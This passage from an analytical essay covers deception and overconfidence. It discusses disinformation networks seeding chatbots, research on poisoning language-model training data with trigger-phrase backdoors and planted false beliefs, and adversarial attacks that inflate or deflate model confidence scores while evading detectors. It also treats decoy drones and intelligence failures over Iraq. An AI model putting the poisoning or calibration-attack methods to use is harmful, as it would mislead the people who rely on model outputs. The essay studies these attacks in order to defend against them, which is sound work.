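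Now suppose there is a 30% chance that one deceiver controls all three sources and, as in the earlier single-report example, always reports the opposite of the truth. Then

P(claim | three reports) = (0.7 × 0.8³) / (0.7 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ + 0.3) ≈ 0.54

The final 0.3 is there because the deceiver produces three matching reports every time the claim is false. Three honest sources would all make the same mistake less than 1% of the time, so if the claim is false, the reports almost certainly came from him. A model that treats them as independent will say 98%, which is 44 points too high. A single report would have supported 56%, so the two extra reports should slightly lower the reader's confidence. Ten matching reports would support only 20%. (The deceiver in the Fortitude table pushed his claim whether or not it was true, which is why three reports there still supported 68%.)

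Even a 10% chance that the three reports are innocent copies of one honest report lowers the right confidence from 98% to 95%, which triples the chance that the claim is false.

Software can easily remove identical copies from a set of search results, but translated, shortened or reworded copies are harder to detect. A language model can write such copies in bulk.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and influencers, in dozens of languages, on sites that look unrelated. By one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged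 only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concludes that the network is aimed at search engines and AI models more than at people.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some of those refuted the claim. The other errors may have come from the outlets that the network copies, which had published the same claims, so the audit doesn't show how many errors the network caused.

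Blocking the network's sites would not remove its claims either. Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, but according to The Decoder it then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. In the same round of tests, six of ten chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Euronews (2025) reported that several cited Pravda sites. An analyst who checked one of those six against another would have found that they agreed.

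Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated false claims far less often than NewsGuard had reported. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts, several times each, from locations in Manchester and Bern. Of 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. UTS (2025) describes an admittedly anecdotal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checks.

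Much like copied reports, the 416 answers are weaker evidence than 416 independent ones would be. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers every time, so most of the repeats added little. The fourth, Google's Gemini, gave two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim.

| Test | Prompts | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 15 false claims, with a third of the prompts seeking misinformation | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
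| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, five of them from NewsGuard | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Lin and Blachez, published July 2026 | 10 pro-China claims, ordinary users' questions | 220 per language | 24% repeated the claim in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims from Russia, China and Iran, ordinary users' questions | 180 | About 25% failed to refute the claim |

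The tests used different chatbots, claims and scoring rules, so the table doesn't show whether chatbots are improving. The range of results shows how much the choice of questions matters.

Alyukov and colleagues think most of the errors come from data voids, topics that reputable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever else exists. Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites in their test came in response to narrow questions, such as those about alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Lin and Blachez's results fit this explanation. Chatbots repeated 35% of the false claims about Taiwan, where local news gets little international coverage, and 20% of those about the West.

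This is reassuring for most of the public, who rarely ask such narrow questions, but much less so for an intelligence analyst, who asks about a ship's cargo precisely because no newspaper has covered it. Data voids and manipulation can also occur together, since an adversary may choose a topic because nobody else writes about it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially.

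### What the audits leave out

None of these tests measured confidence. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation whether it repeated the claim firmly or added a caution. Its 34% may therefore include both answers that sound nearly certain and answers that sound like guesses, so it can't be used to calculate a calibration gap.

The wording of the answers would also be hard to convert into a probability. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, one chatbot replied that he had done so "reportedly due to" critical posts. It hedged only the reason and stated the ban as fact, though the ban never happened. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to a magazine that had never published it. Its answer did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A grader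 who read the whole answer might call it cautious, even though a busy officer might stop reading before that paragraph.

Hedging can be a mistake too. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, thirty answers cited a Pravda site without supporting its claim, and a third of those presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader who should have been nearly certain that the claim was false might think it was as likely to be true as false, which is enough for a deceiver who only wants to create doubt.

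### A falsehood the model has already learned

A model that has learned a false claim in training may use it to confirm a planted document. Suppose a model starts at 50%, reads one report of a claim in training, and moves to 80%. Later, a search returns the same report. If the model treats its memory of the first copy as independent evidence, the second raises its confidence to 94%. Both copies have the same origin, so its confidence should stay at 80% if that origin is honest. If there is a 30% chance that a deceiver controls the origin and reports the opposite of the truth, its confidence should be 56%. Comparing a document with memory can expose a single forgery, but it makes the error worse when the memory comes from the same false report.

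Copies of a false claim can reach the training data through respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used Pravda sites as sources. A model trained on Wikipedia could learn such a claim as an encyclopedia's statement and keep no record of where the editor found it. An analyst can at least open the page behind a search result. The Israeli research institute INSS points out that when the original manipulation happens further upstream, a user may never see it.

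State media's wording is already common in at least some training data. According to a 2026 study in *Nature*, cited by Lin and Blachez, almost a quarter of the material about Chinese leaders and institutions in one widely used open dataset overlapped substantially with state-coordinated phrasing. This figure measures overlap in wording, so it doesn't show how many false claims a model learned or how confident it is in them.

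An adversary may need only a few hundred documents to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make attacks on large models impractical.

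Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which here indicates how random the model's text had become. They did not test whether a model believed a false claim or how confident it was. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behavior, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all. In a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect.

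The figure of 250 also can't be applied directly to false beliefs because ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in the clean data taught the models a different response to it. 250 documents making a false claim about a famous battle might have no effect against thousands of accurate accounts, while a false claim about an obscure shipping company might have no competition. If so, training data are vulnerable on obscure subjects, as web searches are, though Souly and colleagues' experiments don't test this.

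To study false beliefs, researchers train models on invented documents that all treat a false statement as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that consistency between the documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered more than realistic documents or apparently credible sources. A network that publishes the same story on 150 sites provides both consistency and repetition.

Beliefs that a model learns in training are also harder to dislodge than those it takes from its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared two methods. One trained a separate model on each of 25 false facts, using 10,000 documents per fact. The other trained a model to accept whatever facts its prompt listed. The model that took its facts from the prompt gave them up more easily when challenged over several turns of conversation. An analyst who tests a chatbot by asking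 "are you sure?" may therefore catch a claim that came from a planted page but miss one that the model learned in training. Resistance to challenge is only a rough substitute for a stated probability, but it is closer to a measure of confidence than anything the chatbot audits recorded.

A partial check is to ask an older model whose training data end before the claim first appeared. That model can't have learned the claim in training, so its starting estimate is independent of the campaign. But it will also lack any honest information published after its cutoff.

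### Corrupting data as a military strategy

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as AI takes over more of the analysis of large datasets, militaries can pursue a strategy of corrupting the data their opponents rely on. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support military decisions, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases. They add that corrupted data could also affect civilian uses.

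Adversaries have more incentive to plant falsehoods when AI systems share models and datasets. A falsehood in shared training data can mislead more people than a forged document in one office's files, because it can reach the users of every system trained on that data. If two agencies using such systems compare their conclusions, they may take their agreement as confirmation, although neither has an independent source.

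In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of its adversaries' military AI, and warns that adversaries may do the same to American systems. He expects corrupted data to make errors more likely, especially when combined with camouflage and decoys, but not certain. He also counts it as a success if an adversary stops trusting its AI and returns to slower human methods. An attacker with that aim would not need to make a model overconfident, and might even want the attack discovered.

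Krohley's *Anchoring Intelligence* (2025) warns that military AI platforms draw on an internet that is filling with synthetic content, and proposes that people on the ground supply the platforms with regular, structured reports. This could help a great deal, because one report from outside the adversary's control can be better evidence than a hundred web pages with a common origin. But the adversary could control the people who write the reports, as the British controlled Germany's sources in Britain in 1944, so analysts would still have to rule this out.

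## Decoys, false signals and inputs that raise a confidence score

False evidence can also be physical. Russia attacks Ukraine with armed drones and sends with them unarmed foam or wooden decoys built to look much the same on radar. A model that reads radar or camera data may confidently label a decoy as an armed drone, and a language model may then report that label as fact.

### How a picture becomes a score

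An image-recognition model turns a picture into numbers that show how strongly it matches patterns the model learned from labeled examples. For a tank, these might include a long barrel and a flat turret. The model combines the numbers into a raw score z for each label it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into percentages:

Confidence in label k = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model can label a picture "tank", "truck" or "empty field", and gives one picture raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 for those labels. Its confidence in "tank" is then 95%. An inflatable tank with the right barrel and turret might get the same raw scores, and so the same 95%. The percentages have to add up to 100, so a model with no label for decoys must divide all its confidence among the labels it has. If it also had the label "decoy" and gave that a score of 5, its confidence in "tank" would fall to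 49%. But it can only learn that label from pictures of decoys, and the enemy has good reason to hide a new design until it is needed.

A model can pass a calibration test and still be badly wrong about decoys. Suppose it labels 100 vehicles as tanks with 90% confidence, and 90 of them really are tanks. The enemy then sets out 90 decoys that get the same score. The model now labels 190 objects as tanks with 90% confidence, but only 47% of them are real, a calibration gap of 43 points.

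Large gaps between confidence and accuracy can occur even without decoys. Air Force Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, even though its confidence score was 90%. A general responsible for intelligence called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia has used two main kinds of decoy drone since 2024, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports that each carries a reflector called a Luneburg lens, which makes it look enough like an armed Shahed on radar for defenders to treat it as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that half of the drones in Russian swarms were decoys, though the headline of one linked article says about 40%. At either share, if a radar model cannot tell decoys from armed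 drones, its confidence that a given drone is armed should be only 50% to 60%.

More recent counts often mix the types. NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026) gives Ukraine's total for the night before November 1, but that figure combines Shaheds with both kinds of decoy. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in late November Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet-powered Shaheds (23%) and failed to neutralize roughly 70 other drones (9%). These figures imply about 1,100 jets and 800 other drones. If none of the jets was a decoy, decoys made up at most about 40% of that week's drones, and a fast drone was almost certainly armed. A radar model could then use speed to help distinguish armed drones from decoys, at least until Russia built a jet-powered decoy.

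*Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's military intelligence agency, Russia now has an armed version of the Gerbera decoy with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometers. A model that has learned to treat every Gerbera as harmless would be confident that this one is harmless too, even if it identified the drone correctly.

Defenders who fire at a decoy are not necessarily overconfident. If half the drones are armed, a $1 million missile is worth firing when an armed drone would do more than $2 million of damage. Maurin says Western interceptors cost from several hundred thousand dollars to several million, while a decoy costs less than $10,000. Ukraine's Sting interceptor costs about $2,500, so at the same odds it is worth firing at a drone that would do more than $5,000 of damage if armed, and defenders have less need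 to know which drones are armed.

There is good evidence that Russia uses decoys and that they can waste expensive missiles, but these accounts don't report what score any model gave a decoy. Maurin writes that he is proposing the effect of decoys on automated classifiers and has not observed it. He did observe people react to a false signal. In January 2025, from a command post at Pokrovsk, he pretended over the radio to be in a disputed trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers, apparently Russian, coming out to check. Maurin also has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys.

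Maurin expects a model trained on confirmed examples to recognize a decoy design it has seen before. If he is right, a new design works best the first time, so an adversary has reason to save it for a major attack, just as Axelrod's deceiver has reason to save a double agent.

### Signals made for machines to read

In US doctrine, the target of deception is normally the enemy commander, and the enemy's sensors are only a way to reach that commander. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, describe this principle but add that deception can also target the machines people rely on. Maurin goes further and argues that the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision is now a target. A decoy meant for a model only has to reproduce the features that the model uses, so it might not fool an analyst who looked at the same picture.

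Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) warns that generative AI can produce false radar, heat and sound signatures to deceive other machines. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks had already described hypothetical automated planners that would fill an opponent's sensors with misleading data. It added that a program for detecting fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and that an adversary could spoil those examples by adding the telltale flaws of a fake to its real signals. A detector trained on them might then dismiss a real signal with high confidence. Both articles discuss what is possible without measuring how well it works.

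### What the Maven figures measure

Journalists often put the accuracy of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, at 60%, compared with 84% for people. The numbers come from a Bloomberg report, and later accounts of that report differ.

| Account | What the figures describe | Maven | People | Maven in bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Kyiv Independent | Identifying a tank | about 60% | 84% (soldiers) | 30% in snow |
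| Air Force Times, 2026 | Identifying objects overall | roughly 60% | 84% (analysts) | below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility |

The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* is probably the safer account because it specifies what the people and the model were trying to identify. Air Force Times dates the Bloomberg report to 2024. The Kyiv Independent cites that report alongside a New York Times article, which OECD's *US Military's Project Maven AI Causes Harm and Faces Limitations* (2024) dates to April 23, 2024. The figures are therefore more than two years old and are weak evidence of how well Maven's models recognize a tank today.

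They also can't show overconfidence, because neither account reports Maven's confidence. Neither mentions decoys. Camouflage is a separate problem. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

### How doubt can disappear from a summary

CSIS says Maven's users can check the labels its models assign, but they may have little time to do so. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterward, according to GZERO Media's (2026) summary of the reporter Katrina Manson's account. At 5,000 a day, that is about one target every 17 seconds around the clock. Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding.

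Doubt about a sensor's detections could be lost in several ways before the report is written. (This is reasoning about how such a system could fail, and no experiment on Maven supports it.) If the software draws a box around every detection above a 60% cutoff, one at 61% looks the same on the map as one at 99%. If a language model then receives the boxes without their scores, its input doesn't show which detections were doubtful. Even with the scores, the model may write "three tanks entered the wood" for three independent detections at 70%, although the chance that all three are tanks is only 34%.

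Adding up detections makes overconfidence worse when the errors have a common cause. In the earlier example, there are only 90 tanks, but 190 detections at 90% confidence imply about 171. An analyst might reasonably feel sure of that estimate, because the true number would rarely differ from it by more than eight if the errors were independent. They are not independent here, since the same trick produced nearly all of them. German intelligence made a similar mistake in 1944, when it counted more than 40 Allied divisions that did not exist.

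A second sensor helps only if it can distinguish the decoy from a real target. An inflatable tank may fool a camera but show up cold to a thermal sensor. If the enemy puts a heater inside, the two sensors agree, and software that treats their readings as independent becomes more confident that the tank is real, even though the enemy faked both.

A summary could keep some of this doubt by stating which sensors detected the object, what scores their models gave, and whether anyone had checked for decoys.

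### Attacks that leave the label alone

An adversary can also corrupt a model's confidence without changing any of the labels it assigns. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, tested this by making very small changes to the pixels of ordinary photographs. ResNet50, a widely used model, labeled 76% of the pictures correctly both before and after the changes. Users often accept only a model's most confident answers, and the error rate among those, averaged over every possible cutoff, rose from 7% to 46%. A user would have done better by accepting answers at random, since only 24% of all the labels were wrong.

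In another test, the researchers attacked a model using full knowledge of it, and almost all of the 20% of labels it was most confident in were wrong. In one example, a model mistook binoculars for a tank, and they ended up with a higher confidence score than a real tank.

An accuracy test can't detect an attack that changes only a model's confidence scores. In a hypothetical example, a model labels 100 vehicles and gets 80 right. It gives 95% confidence to 60 labels, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% to the other 40, of which 23 are right. Its accuracy stays at 80% even if an attacker changes the scores so that the 20 wrong labels get 95% and the 80 right ones get 60%.

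| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration gap | 0 | −13 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.51 |
| Brier score | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Labels above 90% confidence | 60, of which 57 are right | 20, all wrong |

Accuracy doesn't reveal the damage, because it depends only on the labels, which haven't changed. The calibration gap is misleading too, because it makes the model look too cautious even though a commander who acts only above 90% confidence will be wrong every time. Expected calibration error and the Brier score do reveal the damage, but testers can calculate them only if they know the right answers for the pictures the attacker altered. If they test on clean pictures, every number in the first column will still look fine.

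Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) measured something very similar on real models in *Calibration Attacks*. One attack raised confidence in wrong labels and lowered it in right ones. It increased expected calibration error from 0.05 to 0.61 and reduced average confidence from 92% to 50%, while accuracy stayed at 88%.

A second attack raised only the model's confidence, to an average of 99.6%. The calibration gap grew from 3.5 points to only 11.5, because a model that is right 88% of the time can't be more than 12 points overconfident on average. The same attack on a model that is right 60% of the time could produce a gap of about 40 points. The attack is therefore most dangerous for models that already make many mistakes, perhaps because of snow or camouflage.

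Raising confidence was harder than lowering it. On one set of pictures that the model was initially about 90% sure of, lowering its confidence by ten points took a median of 6 queries, and raising it by about as much took 31. The attack was also hard to detect. Three detection programs recognized ordinary tampering with 83% to 99% accuracy, but they scored only 51% to 75% against the version that raised confidence. Guessing would score 50%. They did better when the attacker had used the model's internal details.

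Newer models that give written answers to questions about pictures have the same weakness. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered pictures while keeping every word of the answer the same. They tested four small open models with seven measures of confidence on three sets of questions. After the pictures were altered, wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones in 83 of the 84 combinations. A filter that accepted only confident answers let through up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. Having a separate model check the answers helped somewhat when the attacker had no access to the checker, but an attacker with full access could make the checker worse than chance as well.

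The researchers trained new measures of confidence to resist the attack, but the more resistant a measure was, the worse it distinguished right answers from wrong ones on unaltered pictures.

It is far from clear that an enemy could do this in war. In the main experiments by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, the attacker had full access to the model and prepared each picture separately, and the altered pictures did not work on other models. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a model without seeing inside it, but they also had to alter the picture itself. An army that paints a tank can't directly edit the enemy's picture of it, so it would need to tamper with the sensor feed or supply the picture through a source it controls. The strongest attacks also require knowing the correct labels, which is less of an obstacle in war than in the laboratory because an army that sets out decoys knows which of its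 tanks are real.

### Confidence that a model states in words

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) designed attacks to lower the confidence that language models state, so their results don't show that an attacker can raise it. Changes such as typos, synonyms and added words cut average confidence by up to 30 percentage points and often changed the answer too. For the two stronger models they tested, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the average drop was only about 4 to 7 points. Common defenses mostly failed or made things worse. All the models tested are now old.

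A deceiver may also want to lower confidence, for example so that a commander ignores a true warning. When the same researchers tried existing attacks meant only to cause wrong answers, accuracy fell while stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. Li and colleagues found much the same with planted comments on web pages. An adversary may therefore be able to make a language model overconfident just by causing more mistakes, if the model stays about as sure of itself.

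## Expecting deception: checklists and the cost of too much suspicion

Intelligence agencies have long trained analysts to look for deception. A developer could put much of the same advice into a language model's instructions, but it might not help. In 2002, American analysts who fully expected Iraq to deceive them became confident that it had weapons it did not have, and they believed an informant who was making things up.

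### Questions to ask about a source

One checklist for American analysts has four parts, each with an acronym. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits it to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst who published it in a handbook. The table applies the checklist to a manifest that lists weapons components.

| Part | Questions about the manifest |
|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means (MOM) | Who would gain if the navy boarded this ship? Could he make a convincing forgery and get it to the analyst? |
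| Past opposition practices (POP) | Has he forged shipping papers before? |
| Manipulability of sources (MOSES) | Could he control the informant, website or database that supplied the manifest? |
| Evaluation of evidence (EVE) | Does the manifest agree with records he can't reach? |

The first three parts of the checklist help an analyst estimate d, the probability that a deceiver controls the source. In the fourth, the analyst looks for traces of a forgery. A good forger leaves few, so finding none should lower d only a little. The checklist has no rule for turning the answers into a number, so two analysts who agree on every answer could still disagree widely about d.

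The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) tells analysts to judge a source and its information separately, because an excellent source may pass on third-hand information. It also advises them to consider denial and deception during these checks, not in a separate review. Its questions about satellite pictures include whether the target knows what the satellites can do. The answer largely determines how strongly an empty picture suggests that nothing is there. The primer also warns against questions that assume their own answer, such as "Where is the WMD in Iraq?"

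A more doubtful claim in the primer's introduction is that analysts who use more of these techniques will be more confident in their assessments. They probably will be, but the added confidence is justified only if the techniques make them more accurate.

### A matrix with a column for deception

The best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which Heuer set out in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts often check evidence only against the explanation they favor, and overlook that it fits others equally well. With ACH, the analyst lists all the hypotheses, including deception, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every hypothesis, because it doesn't help choose between them, and then picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how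 far the result depends on a few items or assumptions, and lists future observations that would change it.

Here is an invented matrix for the ship. ACH uses only the words. The percentages in brackets are the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true. The last two rows use them to apply Bayes' rule, assuming the three pieces of evidence are independent.

| Evidence | Weapons components on board | Ordinary cargo, honest mistake in the manifest | Ordinary cargo, planted manifest |
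|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest lists weapons components | Consistent (60%) | Inconsistent (5%) | Consistent (90%) |
| Ship keeps to its usual route | Inconsistent (30%) | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) |
| Port's weight records match ordinary cargo | Inconsistent (20%) | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) |
| Inconsistent items | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before the evidence | 30% | 68% | 2% |
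| Probability after the evidence | 20% | 52% | 28% |

Under ACH, the planted manifest is the best explanation, because nothing in the matrix counts against it. But an honest mistake is almost twice as likely under Bayes' rule, because planted manifests are rare in this example. If the starting probability of a planted manifest were raised to 10%, with the increase taken from the honest mistake, the final probability of a planted manifest would be 68%. The answer depends heavily on the starting probability, which ACH doesn't use.

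This problem is worse for deception than for most hypotheses. An analyst can usually imagine a deceiver who would have arranged any given piece of evidence, so the entries in the deception column tend to be marked "consistent". Choosing the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies will then favor deception, however rare it is.

The column is still worth having. Without it, the probability of weapons components would be 28% instead of 20%, and the analyst would have no reason to check whether the manifest was planted.

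### What happened when people used the method

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization a problem with a calculable answer. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. The largest tribe made up 45% of the population, but given all the evidence, the most likely answer was a smaller tribe, the Conda, with a 46% probability. Half the analysts, chosen at random, had half a day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and were told to use it. The rest used whatever method they liked.

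Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who answered. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. Only three of the trained analysts took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. The trained analysts were also less consistent. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, while none of the 16 untrained analysts whose work allowed the comparison were inconsistent.

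The training did improve some habits. Twenty trained analysts and eight untrained ones considered how well each fact distinguished between the tribes, and 15 trained analysts and one untrained one checked how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions. But only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it, not as the manual describes it.

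The study also couldn't show the main benefit ACH might have against a deceiver. The problem listed all four tribes, so nobody had to think of a missing hypothesis, and the instructions said the man had taken a truth serum, so nobody had to consider whether he was lying. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but less so for remembering to ask whether someone is lying.

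Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, came closer to the conditions of intelligence work by giving 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability. Those who used ACH gave probabilities that were no more consistent with one another than those of a control group.

Whitesmith (2020), in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, ran the most relevant test, adapting the intelligence on Iraq's weapons into a case for participants to assess. The version of ACH that the British government teaches had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias (the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes) or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people. The experiment was small and had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it doesn't show that ACH is useless. The possibility of deception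 or dishonesty influenced participants' judgments of credibility more than anything else did. People evidently become suspicious without using ACH, though they may not suspect the right sources.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, got much better results from the same 50 analysts by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%. But averaging works when people make different mistakes. If all the analysts have read the same forged manifest, they will err in the same direction, and the average will keep most of the error.

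### How Iraq had earned the suspicion

Analysts in 2002 had good reasons to think that Iraq was hiding something. In November 1990, analysts had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, partly because they had detected no coordinated program. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found a large program that was much further along than almost anyone had expected. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agents. In 1995 Iraq began to admit its true production, which totaled 30,165 liters, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the presidential WMD Commission's 2005 report. Iraq had hidden these programs successfully, and it later obstructed United Nations inspectors.

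So an analyst who went through the checklist would have found a motive, ample means and a long record of deception. But these general facts about Iraq couldn't show whether it still had anything to hide. It had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and from outside, secretly destroying weapons can look much like hiding them.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, days before Congress voted on authorizing war. It stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, had biological weapons and was making chemical weapons again. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, no stockpiles of biological agents and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons.

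The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the intelligence behind the estimate in 2004. Its staff tried to see the evidence as the analysts had, by disregarding what investigators had learned since the invasion. They went through some 45,000 pages and found no unambiguous intelligence that Iraq was still producing illicit weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The analysts had attributed this lack of data to Iraq's sophisticated denial and deception.

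The WMD Commission criticizes the analysts because their suspicion of hidden weapons "hardened into a presumption", not because they had the suspicion. They then required proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some took contrary evidence as a sign of further concealment.

The clearest example is a set of high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". Postwar investigators decided that the tubes were most likely for 81-millimeter rockets.

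An analyst could have allowed for a cover story without ignoring the evidence. Suppose rockets and centrifuges start out equally likely. Iraq would claim the tubes were for rockets in either case, so the claim doesn't change the odds, but the tubes' exact match to rocket sizes does. Suppose that match had a 90% chance of occurring if the tubes were for rockets and a 30% chance if they were for centrifuges, allowing for the possibility that Iraq chose rocket sizes as a disguise. The probability of centrifuges then falls to 25%. These figures are invented, but any reasonable ones would point toward rockets.

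### The man they believed

The same analysts were far less suspicious of an informant who told them Iraq had the weapons. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who described mobile factories for biological agents. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him. Americans could not question him because the foreign service he was talking to said he would refuse to speak to them.

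American intelligence agencies grew more confident that Iraq had biological weapons as his reports accumulated. In December 2000 an intelligence report said that a single credible source "suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 a CIA center judged that production was continuing. In September 2002 the CIA's director told senators "we know" that Iraq could make biological agents in mobile units, and the estimate that October expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The rise from "suggests" to "we know" was based mainly on one man whom no American agency had properly checked. That is better evidence of overconfidence than the wrong judgment alone, since even calibrated analysts are sometimes wrong when they are highly confident.

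Nobody had done the checking because each group left it to another. The Defense Intelligence Agency's collectors saw themselves as a "conduit" and considered a source validated if analysts found his information credible. The analysts found it credible largely because it matched what they already believed. His credibility therefore rested on the same belief that his reports were supposed to support.

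Three other sources, each with one report, seemed to confirm his account. One took back his story in October 2003. Another had come through an Iraqi exile group, and in May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that he was a fabricator. But the agency did not withdraw his report, and by July analysts were using it again. It then went into the October 2002 estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

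A German official also advised the CIA not to bother meeting Curveball and suggested that he might be a fabricator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Several CIA officers later said they had passed on doubts to senior officials, though agency officials dispute this. The CIA did not formally withdraw his reports until May 2004.

Analysts could have raised these doubts in 2000 by using MOSES and EVE, the two parts of the checklist about sources and evidence. But they suspected the Iraqi government of deception, and they doubted statements that Iraq had no weapons. Heuer had warned two decades earlier that analysts who become more alert to deception may dismiss the wrong evidence, because the evidence that looks deceptive will usually be whatever contradicts their beliefs.

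Iraq is an imperfect test of the methods described above. The Senate committee found that the presumption was so strong that agencies did not use their formal procedures for challenging assumptions. Those procedures might have helped, but they offer little protection against overconfidence if people skip them when they feel sure.

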